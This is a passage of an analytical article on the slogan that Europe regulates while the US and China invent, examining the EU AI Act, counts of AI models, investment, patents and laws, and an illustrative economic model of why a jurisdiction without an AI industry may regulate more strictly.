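# Regulation versus invention in technology policy, and its effect on AI governance

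## What the claim says and who makes it

Critics of the European Union (EU) use the slogan "The US innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates" to complain that the EU writes rules for products that other countries invent. Their usual example is artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a general law on the technology, while American and Chinese companies were building nearly all of the most capable AI models. The complaint is hard to test because it combines several claims, and evidence for one may not bear on another.

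### The slogan and its history

Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase. Vision's *Beyond Overinvestment in Large Language Models* describes it as a saying that has circulated in American universities for years and whose origin "remains unclear". One early use is in Greg Ip's column *Europe Regulates Its Way to Last Place*, which the Wall Street Journal published online at the end of January 2024 and the blog thingfinder (2024) reposted in February. Ip wrote that "never before" had the line "so aptly captured" the three regions, so his readers presumably knew it already and older examples probably exist. By June 2024 Dans (2024) was using a Spanish version in which the United States invents and China copies. Hinds, in *Estados Unidos supera a la Union Europea*, reports that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, repeated the slogan after Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central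 Bank, presented his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness.

Versions of the claim differ on what China does. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) quotes one in which China "manufactures", while Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, wrote that China "innovates some more". Birchard's wording better describes China today. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025) finds that the United States leads overall in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, but that China is narrowing the gap and already excels at AI that processes video and audio. HKUST IEMS, a research institute in Hong Kong, concludes that China has begun to produce radical novelties in AI as well as apply other people's.

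The complaint that Europe over-regulates is about four decades older than the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, trace it through three waves. In the "Eurosclerosis" debate of the 1980s, commentators called Europe over-regulated compared with the United States and Japan. From 2002 the EU ran a "Better Regulation" programme, which treated the burden of rules as a problem for competitiveness. In the current wave, which began around 2020, the same burden is presented as a strategic weakness amid rivalry between the United States and China. Business groups were pressing the point before the current wave. In February 2016, EBX News (2016) reported on a conference where BusinessEurope, the EU's main business lobby, promoted an "innovation principle" that would make lawmakers check each policy for harm to Europe's capacity to innovate.

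### Invention, adoption and the frontier

Invention here means creating a new technology or advancing its frontier. Adoption means using a technology that somebody else made. For example, a hospital in Lyon that installs an American AI model adopts AI without inventing anything. Economists often place innovation between the two, which Tomić and Dragičević, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, define as an invention brought to market.

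The slogan does not distinguish inventing something from commercialising it, a difference that matters particularly for Europe. In 1995 a European Commission Green Paper gave the name "European paradox" to the perceived failure of European countries to turn good science into products that sell. *Europe's Innovators Are Waking Up* (Merli, 2025) cites a newer sign of the same problem. Maurizio Sobrero, a professor at the University of Bologna, and his coauthors looked at patent applications that cited research funded by the European Research Council. Of the 20 firms with the most such applications, more than half were American. If that pattern is general, Europe's shortfall lies partly in commercialising inventions, and a count of successful companies will understate how much Europeans invent.

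Ownership complicates the count further. According to ITIF (2025), an American think tank, DeepMind, one of the earliest AI laboratories, started in the United Kingdom in 2010 and was bought by Google in 2014. Its later work could count as British or American invention, depending on the counting rule. "Europe" is also ambiguous. Draghi's report covers only the EU, though Fortune (2026) notes that many of the same problems affect non-members such as the United Kingdom, which the AI Act does not bind.

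Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all based in the United States, and Chinese companies come next. No company based in the EU is among the leaders.

### How the EU makes a regulation, and what the AI Act requires

An EU regulation directly binds people and companies in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the text. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can each amend it, and both must agree on the same version. They usually reach agreement in a "trilogue", a negotiation among the three institutions. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The last trilogue ended on 8 December 2023 after 37 hours, according to *The European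 AI Act is here!* by Thierry Breton (2023), then the commissioner for the internal market. The law firm Gide (2024) reported that the member states' representatives approved the deal unanimously on 2 February 2024. Formal adoption followed later that year.

The AI Act sorts AI mainly by the harm it might do. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. It permits high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Developers of these models must document how they built and tested them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for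 complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce the risks found, report grave incidents and secure the model against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. The duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The heaviest fines under the Act reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act's duties.

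### Four claims that can be true or false separately

People who use the slogan may mean any of the following:

1. Some places make more rules than inventions.
2. Their rules reduce their invention.
3. Their lack of invention leads them to make more rules.
4. A place that does not invent a technology governs it badly or without authority.

When a place has a small technology industry and many rules, the rules may be holding back invention, the lack of industry may be leading to more rules, or something else may be causing both. Repealing the rules should help if they are suppressing invention. But if the rules result from the lack of an industry, repeal would not create one, and trying to build one would be more promising.

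The plainest reading of the claim is that Europe produces more rules than inventions. Bolt (2026) made this claim in September on the American conservative site Townhall, in *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry*, whose headline also mentions "plenty of new AI rules". Merli, writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, quotes the slogan as the critics' summary and concedes that Europe has not produced a single major AI player, but replies that AI is one sector among several. Denmark's Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, ranked fourth among the world's drug companies by market value, and Germany's BioNTech developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer in record time. Europe also regulates medicines closely, so the imbalance may hold for AI but not for technology in general.

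Most of the political argument is about the claim that rules reduce invention. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also said America's lead was "no accident", because an open regulatory environment had encouraged its companies to experiment and invest.

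European critics had been making the same case at home. EPICENTER (2025), a network of European think tanks, blames "self-imposed hurdles, including excessive regulation", along with fragmented markets and a risk-averse mindset. Drawing on a 2016 book by Fredrik Erixon and Björn Weigel, it ranks complex, constantly changing regulation as the top obstacle to innovation, followed closely by the precautionary principle, which it describes as the rule that a product must be proven safe before anyone may adopt it. DigitalEurope, a technology lobby in Brussels, warned in a passage Birchard quotes that "complex regulations hinder European companies' growth and scalability". A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that inventors learn by trial and error, and that demanding near-perfection at the start cuts the trials short. Regulators sometimes respond with a "sandbox", in which a company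 may try a product on a limited group under supervision. The commentary objects that a small group cannot reveal the value of products that improve as more people use them.

Some of the critics' evidence is weak. *Who's Leaving Whom in the Dust?*, from the American think tank CSIS, asserts that the EU lost years of growth because it decided to regulate technology in the 1990s. It notes that the US economy grew 19 percent between 2008 and 2018, while Europe's grew somewhat more than 11 percent. Those years include the euro area's debt crisis, so the comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap, if any, came from technology rules.

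European leaders have moved partly towards the critics' view. In a speech while the AI Act was still being negotiated, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for regulation that was "controlled, not punitive, to preserve innovation" (Firstpost, *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence*, 2023). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised at the Paris summit to "cut red tape". In his report, Draghi names regulatory burden as one of the main causes of the EU's competitiveness gap, but he also calls for about €800 billion a year in additional spending, which would make little sense if regulation were the only cause.

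The best-known academic opponent of the claim is Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School, who coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, she accepts that the United States leads and that digital rules can sometimes impede innovation, but attributes the gap to other causes, including Europe's divided market and shortage of venture capital. Merli also gives most weight to finance and fragmentation, and quotes Francesca Pasinelli, a former head of an Italian medical research charity, who grants "some truth" to the reputation for overregulation but calls it "not the whole story". Tomić and Dragičević reject the claim outright, based on patent data. Breton went further and called the AI Act a "launchpad" for European startups, though this was a hope he expressed on the night of the deal, before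 the law had applied to anyone.

Another defence of the rules concerns adoption. Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation, a German think tank, told Birchard that European companies need transparency about AI models because "they need to know what they're buying". A rule could help buyers in this way and still burden the people who build models, so evidence about one effect does not settle the other.

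Fewer people argue that a lack of invention leads to rules, and those who do mostly attribute a motive to the regulators. Bioplastics News (2025), a trade publication, takes the slogan to mean that the Commission "wants to be important by regulating every aspect of business and life". In a letter to the Trump administration in late 2025, American business representatives alleged a commercial motive, accusing the EU of exporting its regulatory burdens "to help shore up its own competitiveness" (quoted in Baron Public Affairs, 2026).

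Officials rarely talk that way. Günther Oettinger came close as an EU commissioner in the 2010s, when he complained that the Americans had "the data, the business models and so the power". The industry blog Project DISCO criticised the speech as jingoistic. But resentment of a foreign lead doesn't prove that the lead caused any particular law. Tomić and Dragičević point to another explanation, long favoured by political scientists, that the EU relies mainly on rules because it lacks the taxing and spending powers of a federal state. On that account, it would regulate heavily even if it had a flourishing AI industry.

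In Toulouse, on the Monday after the AI Act deal, Macron said that Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors but would be regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", in Brussels Signal's translation (2023). According to Futu News, he added that this was "never a good idea". Two months later, France joined the unanimous approval of the Act. Macron's remark leaves open whether the problem is that a regulator far from the laboratories might misunderstand the technology, or that it might understand the technology but be unable to make anyone obey.

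Vance's objection was about power. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. America could make this kind of threat whether or not the regulator invents anything, although a government with frontier companies of its own might find it easier to resist. Draghi reached a similar conclusion from the European side in *Mario Draghi's Full Speech*. He said that the EU had believed for years that 450 million consumers brought it geopolitical power, and that the American tariffs had exposed this belief as an illusion. He was speaking of trade and defence as well as technology.

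Breton had taken the opposite view while the AI Act was still a proposal. When some technology executives threatened to leave Europe over it, he replied, according to the law firm Kramer Levin, that "no companies will do that, as the EU market is the biggest digital market". Dans also argues, in more measured terms, that foreign companies grudgingly accept the obligations and the occasional fine because Europeans are numerous and comparatively rich. After the tariffs, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) still judged it "premature" for the EU to give up its role as a regulator, because China was competing to set industrial standards that would favour its own manufacturers.

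## Counting rules and counting inventions

The claim that some places make more rules than inventions is hard to check because neither comes in standard units. Researchers have measured invention by counting AI models, investment, patents and papers, and regulation by counting laws, regulators and uses of the word "must". Europe does badly on most measures of invention, but whether it leads in rules depends on which rules are counted.

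### Models, money and patents

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the latest country figures. American institutions released 50 "notable" AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions five. European institutions released two, one from the EU (France) and one from the United Kingdom.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe (including the UK) |
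|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| All documented AI models, total to 2025 | 1,618 | 849 | 666 (with Central Asia) |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 4.2% |
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

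Epoch AI, a research group, compiles the list of notable models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, by its historical significance or by attracting many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not exhaustive, and totals for past years change as Epoch adds models. A model counts for a country if at least one author on its paper works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries.

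The American lead is smaller on Epoch's wider list, which also includes small and obscure models. According to Stanford HAI, the United States had released 1,618 documented models by the end of 2025, while Europe and Central Asia had released 666, including 229 from Britain and 141 from France. That is a lead of about 2.4 to one, compared with 25 to one among the 2025 models that Epoch considers notable.

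Another approach is to measure the computing power used in training. Epoch AI calls this a useful proxy for what a model can do, because models trained with more of it tend to score better on tests. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations relies on the same link. To find models above that threshold, Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed releases by six American developers (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) and one Chinese developer (ByteDance), all known to have enough hardware. It checked other developers more briefly, and searched public leaderboards for any model that scored as well as the weaker models known to exceed the threshold. That search could miss a European model that scored poorly or that nobody had tested. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch's data up to August 2026, shows the United States and China with nearly all the estimated training compute of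 frontier models. These estimates are getting rougher, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish details such as the size of their training data.

Counts also differ in how they classify Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Stanford HAI's ranking of organisations counts DeepMind's research under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025, while its ranking of countries credits the United Kingdom with one. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model to the country of the main organisation behind it, and Poleg divides a multinational model equally among its countries. The choice greatly affects Britain's count, but even if all 12 of Google's models were British, Europe would have at most 14, fewer than half of China's total, and the EU would still have one.

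Europe ranks ahead of China on AI investment in Stanford HAI's chapter on the economy. The figures cover private deals, such as venture capital, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude what large companies spend on their own laboratories and what the Chinese state invests. The state's "guidance funds" put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so Europe's lead may result from counting only private money.

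Sources also disagree about how Europe's share divides. In Stanford HAI's figures, France and Germany together attracted $8.3 billion in 2025, well above Britain's $5.9 billion. *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports OECD data in which the entire EU barely matches the United Kingdom. The OECD counts only venture capital, which may explain part of the difference. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes a common framework that it and the European Commission published in September 2025, partly because existing figures vary so much in scope that readers struggle to tell money spent from money forecast. Despite these differences, the United States leads Europe as a whole by nearly 14 to one.

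China received almost three quarters of the roughly 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. Later inventors cite American patents much more, though, and 44 percent of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 35 percent of European and 19 percent of American ones. Citations are an imperfect guide to quality because inventors favour patents from their own country and patent offices apply different standards. Europe is weak in both volume and citations. That weakness seems particular to AI, since Europe accounted for 17 percent of the world's patent applications across all technologies in 2021, not far behind America's 21 percent, according to Draghi's 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*.

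Academic papers are the exception. Europe published more AI papers than the United States in 2024, and its papers received more citations. The data cover only papers in English, and the country is unknown for 39 percent of them, so the ranking could be wrong. But American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and Chinese institutions to 41, while no European country reached ten.

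### Laws, regulators and restrictions

Critics of the EU most often quote figures from Draghi's report, which counts "around 100 tech-focused laws" and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Cullen International's *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) explains that the number of regulators came from a consultancy. The count covers agencies in the member states, about ten per country. A company that operates across Europe may have to deal with many of them, but the total doesn't measure how strict they are or show whether they have any role in AI.

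The number of laws depends on who draws up the list. Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law* (2026) counts seven EU digital laws in 2000, 20 in 2011 and 88 in 2024. *A dataset of EU legal and policy instruments for the digital world* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025) includes pending proposals and initiatives that will probably lead to legislation, so counting its rows overstates the number of laws in force. A month later, *The top 20 digital laws that all digital policy experts should know* (Zenner and Marcus, 2025) cut the list to 20. The growth since 2011 is harder to dispute than the total, because Bruegel used the same dataset throughout.

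Draghi's report also states that the EU passed around 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the US Congress passed about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions. The report cautions that different legal systems obscure such comparisons, and the problem is serious here because most EU acts are technical measures with which the Commission fills in the details of existing laws. In a study that Brussels Report relays from the newspaper Die Welt, the German employers' association Gesamtmetall counted 1,456 acts that the Commission initiated in 2025, of which 1,333 were technical measures of this kind.

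American agencies also fill in the details of laws, but Draghi's figure for the United States excludes their rules. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a survey from a free-market think tank that wants fewer rules, counts 2,441 final federal rules in 2025, down about a quarter from 2024. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025* (Crews, 2025) reports that over the previous decade agencies issued an average of 23 rules for every law Congress passed. If agencies issued rules at the 2024 rate every year from 2019 to 2024, they produced about 19,500, and the US total exceeds the EU's.

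Counting only AI laws also puts the United States first. Stanford HAI counted the AI-related laws that national legislatures in the G20, a group of large economies, passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States had 25, South Korea 17, France 10, Italy 9, Germany 5 and China 1. The ranking covers countries, so it omits the EU's AI Act, which would count as one law, the same as an American statute on sexual deepfakes. The label "AI-related" is also loose. In September 2025 Italy became known as the first EU member state to pass an AI law, though by this count France has ten.

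A single EU regulation can replace 27 national laws, so a count of laws can make the EU look less regulated than it is. The replacement is rarely complete. Italy's law came on top of the AI Act, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that member states often add their own requirements, a practice known as "gold plating". It also gives the example of a company subject to the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and its cybersecurity law for digital products. Each law has its own deadlines, reporting procedures and authorities, and a count of laws would not capture that burden.

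In the United States, much AI lawmaking happens outside Congress. Stanford HAI counted 150 state AI laws passed in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence". Federal bodies issued another 58 AI-related regulations that year. These counts exclude lawsuits, which can change what companies do without any new law, for instance when families sue the makers of AI companions over a teenager's suicide.

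American totals also include measures that loosen regulation. Stanford HAI's federal count includes President Trump's order to dismantle rules that hinder AI development. The state total probably includes Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits what the government may restrict. Counts of rules generally have this weakness. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Crosswinds* describes an audit of recent federal rules in which about a fifth were deregulatory.

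China's count of one law, by contrast, understates how much it regulates AI, because its agencies can bind companies without a statute. In March 2025, for example, Chinese regulators required labels on AI-generated content.

Some analysts try to get around these problems by counting restrictions in legal texts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports on a project that searches American federal regulations for words such as "shall", "must" and "may not". The project found about 9,750 fewer than in January 2025, a fall of nearly 1 percent, which implies a total of around a million. *Rules without end*, from ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, finds that the EU added nearly 2,500 restrictions on data and privacy in less than a decade. The two figures are not comparable, since one covers all federal regulation and the other only new EU rules in one field. The method also gives minor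 and severe restrictions equal weight.

Europe and America do differ on a narrower measure of strictness, the number of rules that keep data inside national borders or restrict its transfer abroad. According to Stanford HAI, governments in Europe and Central Asia had adopted 66 such measures by 2024, compared with three in North America. The gap is partly because Europe and Central Asia has far more countries. East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 measures.

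All these figures describe law on paper. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and then pushed its main compliance dates back to mid-2026, yet the law counts in full from the day the governor signed it. The EU has also postponed parts of the AI Act. Bruegel calls the implementation of EU law "patchy", with member states slow to write it into national statutes, so a total of 88 digital laws probably overstates what companies face.

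### Rules per notable model

Dividing the number of AI laws by the number of notable models gives a crude test of the slogan. The table below uses the notable models of 2025 and the AI laws passed from 2016 to 2025. The narrow count includes only laws passed by central legislatures and, for the EU, only the AI Act. The wide count adds the 416 laws in Stanford HAI's state-by-state figures to the American total, and the 24 laws of France, Italy and Germany to the EU's.

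| | Notable models | Laws, narrow count | Laws per model | Laws, wide count | Laws per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 25 | 25 |
| United States | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 441 | 8.8 |
| China | 30 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

The order is the same both ways, with the EU first, the United States second and China last. Laws from the other 24 member states would only widen the EU's lead in the wide count. The United States comes first only if the count includes its states but leaves out the EU's members, which gives it 8.8 laws per model against the EU's 1.0. The 24 laws in France, Italy and Germany suggest that the AI Act does not replace national laws, which would be one argument for leaving the members out.

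The choice of models affects the ranking more than the choice of laws does. The EU's position is based on a single notable model, and with three it would have fallen below the United States in the narrow count. Epoch's wider list includes 141 models from France alone, so the narrow count gives the EU at most 0.7 laws per hundred models on that list, compared with 1.5 for the United States. Counting a handful of other EU laws that touch on AI would reverse that result.

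Taken literally, the claim that a place makes more rules than inventions fits America as well as Europe, since the states alone passed three AI laws in 2025 for every notable American model. But every count of models shows Europe's shortage of invention at the frontier. The EU trails both the United States and China by a wide margin in notable models, and Europe is also far behind America in private investment and AI patents. No count reliably shows that the EU has more AI rules than the United States. Unlike Congress, the EU has passed a comprehensive AI law, but a tally of statutes counts that law the same as a ban on deepfakes.

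## Why a place without the industry may regulate it more strictly

A government that looks after its own residents has reason to choose stricter rules when foreigners own the companies that pay to comply, even if it wishes those companies well. People who say that Europe regulates AI because it lacks an AI industry usually blame resentment or officials' wish to feel important, but their explanation doesn't require either motive.

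### Who owns the industry

A simple model shows the effect. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A regulator chooses how strict to make a rule, written s. Each unit of strictness gives residents a benefit b, such as fewer accidents. Consumers bear a cost c, through higher prices or later products, and producers bear a cost k in lost profits. But residents own only a fraction θ of the industry's profits, the domestic producer share, so a regulator who cares only about residents counts θk and ignores the rest. Costs rise with the square of s, because the cheapest precautions come first and each further one costs more. The regulator therefore picks s to maximise

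bs − (c + θk)s²/2

An extra unit of strictness adds b to the benefit and (c + θk)s to the cost. The best choice is where the two are equal:

s* = b/(c + θk)

The table uses b = 12, c = 2 and k = 4. "The world" means residents and foreigners together.

| Domestic producer share (θ) | Chosen strictness (s*) | Gain to residents | Gain to the world | Gain to the world if each unit also prevents harm abroad worth 24 |
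|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 96 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | −36 | 108 |

A regulator whose residents own the whole industry chooses a strictness of 2. One whose residents own none of it chooses 6, even though its public is no more fearful and its officials are no more hostile to business. At that strictness, residents gain 36 and foreign producers lose 72, so the world as a whole loses 36. The critics are in effect complaining that a jurisdiction gets the protection while foreigners pay for it.

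The result changes if the rule also protects people abroad. Suppose that each unit of strictness prevents harm to foreigners worth 24. The best choice for the world is then (12 + 24)/(2 + 4) = 6, which the regulator without an industry also picks, for selfish reasons. The two choices match only because the harm is 24. If it were smaller, this regulator would still be too strict, and if it were larger, it would be too lenient. The country that owns the whole industry still chooses 2, which gives the world 60 of a possible 108. Both governments ignore the safety of foreigners, which makes them more lenient, but the government without an industry also ignores foreign profits, which makes it stricter.

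So whether Europe's rules are too strict in this sense depends on where the harm would occur. If recruitment software in Lyon unfairly rejects applicants, the victims mostly live near Lyon, and a rule against it does little for anyone in Brazil. A general-purpose model that helps criminals write malware could hurt people anywhere, including in countries with no say over how the developer tested it. The AI Act covers both kinds of harm, so the EU could be too strict about one and too lenient about the other.

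The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Foreigners gain little from an EU rule if the developer sells the safer version of its product only in the EU. If it makes the product safer everywhere, they benefit but may also have to pay higher prices. In the model, companies stay in the market however strict the rule is, and θ is fixed. If strict rules stop domestic companies from forming, θ stays low and the regulator has no reason to relax them, so the lack of an industry could be both a cause and a result of the rules.

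### Lobbying, protection and precaution

Real regulators also respond to pressure. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain the rules they want, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. For example, he linked the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s to the strength of the farmers who used trucks and of the railways that competed with them. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman described a politician who balances producers' support against consumers' support. The politician seldom gives either group everything it wants, because each further favour to one loses more support from the other.

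The model can represent lobbying as extra weight on domestic profits. If a government counts each euro of domestic profit as three, a country with a quarter of the industry chooses 12/(2 + 3) = 2.4 instead of 4. The extra weight changes nothing in a country with no industry, because there are no domestic profits to weight. Lobbying therefore widens the gap between places with an industry and places without one. This prediction may not always hold, because foreign companies lobby too, and established companies sometimes want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

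Governments may also use rules to burden foreign companies that compete with domestic ones, as American officials often accuse the EU of doing. This motive makes most sense where domestic companies exist and are losing. It cannot explain strict rules in a place with no industry at all, unless the government hopes to create one. Critics therefore contradict themselves if they say both that Europe has no AI industry and that its AI rules shelter European AI companies.

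Stricter rules may also reflect public demand for precaution. If voters in one place fear a technology more, or care more about avoiding harm, b is larger and the rule is stricter, whoever owns the industry. At b = 18, even the country with the whole industry moves from 2 to 3. Europe regulates medicines closely even though it has several world leaders in that industry, which fits this explanation better than the one about ownership.

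Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a rule is meant to protect the public or domestic producers. In the 1980s the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. European consumers had demanded a ban, but it also shielded European farmers from American competitors. The United States and Canada took the case to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 1998 that the EU had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks.

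One way to test these explanations is to watch what happens when a place acquires an industry. If ownership or lobbying matters most, its government should start asking for looser rules. If protection matters most, the government should want rules that burden foreign companies more than local ones. If the public's fears matter most, the new companies should have little effect on the rules the government wants.

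### Relying on other countries' inventions

The model of ownership takes the location of the industry as given. In *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2012) proposed a reason why invention might concentrate in a few countries, and why the others might be better off allowing this. The final version, *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (2017), opens with a passage by Friedrich Hayek, who wrote that an egalitarian society could advance by using knowledge that others had paid for, but that its progress would be "essentially parasitical".

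In the basic version of their theory, the most advanced country pushes the world's technological frontier forward and the rest build on it. Countries further behind gain more from each success because they have more existing ideas left to adopt. Success depends partly on effort, which nobody can observe, so a government that wants entrepreneurs to try hard must let the successful earn much more than the unsuccessful. People dislike that much risk, so each government weighs growth against security for its residents. It can choose "cutthroat" rewards, which are higher for entrepreneurs who succeed, "cuddly" rewards, which are the same whether they succeed or fail, or a mix of the two.

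If the leader switched to cuddly rewards, the frontier would advance more slowly and every economy, including its own, would eventually grow more slowly. A follower that switches falls further behind the leader but then grows at the same rate, because it keeps absorbing the leader's ideas. Under conditions that include large spillovers between countries and enough dislike of risk, one country therefore stays cutthroat while the others become cuddly.

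Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the model to 20 rich countries between 1970 and 2005, with the United States as leader. They estimated that cuddly rewards produce 82 percent of the growth that cutthroat rewards do. American growth averaged 2.1 percent a year, so by this estimate it would have been about 1.7 percent with cuddly rewards. In the long run, a cuddly follower's income is (g_o/g_c)^(1/φ) times the leader's, where g_o and g_c are the cuddly and cutthroat growth rates and φ measures how strongly ideas spill over. With their estimate of 0.51 for φ, the follower would earn about 68 percent of the leader's income.

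If the follower starts close enough to the leader, however, its residents have higher welfare over time, because they share in the growth without bearing the risk. The leader would like the same arrangement but can't have it, because no other country would then be advancing the frontier. A strong labour movement can even benefit a country by ruling out cutthroat rewards at home, which leaves another country to take the lead.

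The theory is about rewards for successful entrepreneurs and covers neither AI nor safety rules. Its closest link to regulation is a case study of medicines. Most rich countries other than the United States have controlled drug prices, and each has an incentive to pay little and let buyers elsewhere fund the research. American drug companies spent 21.8 percent of their sales on research in 2006, compared with 10.4 percent in Germany and 8.7 percent in France. But British companies spent 23.1 percent even though Britain also controls prices, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that these figures vary a lot from year to year.

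European drug companies also earn much of their money in America. A company's incentive to invent depends on all the places where it sells, so strict rules at home need not ruin that incentive if the company can sell abroad. The arrangement is also less stable than the case study suggests. In 2022 Congress allowed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate some drug prices.

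The theory would make strict European AI rules look less like a mistake. A region that expects American and Chinese companies to keep improving AI can give up some invention for more protection, as long as those companies keep selling to it. Extending the theory to AI this way assumes that regulation is another way of lowering the rewards for success, but some safety rules may barely lower them.

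In *Are the Nordic Countries Really Less Innovative Than the US?*, the Finnish researchers Maliranta, Määttänen and Vihriälä dispute that cuddly countries invent less. They object that the 2012 paper compared countries by patents filed in the United States, where American companies naturally dominate. They instead counted inventions patented in each of the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2008 Sweden had about 88 such patents per million people, Finland 64, Denmark 61 and the United States 49. Sweden and Finland also spent more than the United States on business research as a share of their economies, though Denmark spent slightly less. In manufacturing outside information and communications technology, Finnish workers were 13 percent more productive per hour than American ones, while Swedish workers were 7 percent less productive.

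A newer ranking also supports this. *The Nordic Model Invents The Goods*, from the American think tank People's Policy Project, cites the 2021 Global Innovation Index, which ranked Sweden second in the world, Finland seventh and Denmark ninth. The index also scores conditions such as education and infrastructure, so it only partly measures invention.

These figures seriously challenge the assumption that entrepreneurs need cutthroat rewards, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that small countries rely on large ones. The United States has about 15 times as many people as Sweden, Denmark and Finland combined, and it had roughly ten times as many of these patents. The productivity comparison also leaves out information technology, the industry closest to AI, and no Nordic institution released a notable AI model in 2025. Nordic countries could be as inventive per person as the United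 States and still depend on it for most of the technology they use.

Stiglitz (2015), in *Leaders and followers*, goes further and argues that America itself might invent more with some Nordic institutions. Researchers often care more about recognition from their peers than about money, and a safety net makes it less frightening to try something that may fail. He adds that the US government pays for more than half of the country's basic research, so harsh market incentives can't fully explain its lead. He accepts that some countries may sensibly remain followers, because catching up can cost more than it is worth. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that many important innovations came without large rewards and that better insurance may encourage entrepreneurs. They call their ideas "speculative" and leave it to further research whether the theory explains real differences between countries.

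### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The negotiations over the AI Act offer a partial test, because European developers of large models gained prominence before the text was settled. Mistral AI started in France in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, raised money in the excitement after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to place duties on developers of foundation models, roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of the year, supported a tiered version. It would have subjected the most powerful models to attempts to break their safeguards before release and to outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars.

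France, Germany and Italy objected. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that France and Germany led the resistance, arguing that domestic companies such as Mistral would suffer. In November the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended one meeting early over the issue. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, said that as he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10 percent chance of passing.

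The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes their proposal, under which developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models, including the results of bias tests. There would be no penalties at first, and later penalties would apply only to repeated breaches. The governments argued that the danger lay in the uses of AI "rather than in the technology itself". In Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, gave a second reason, saying that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

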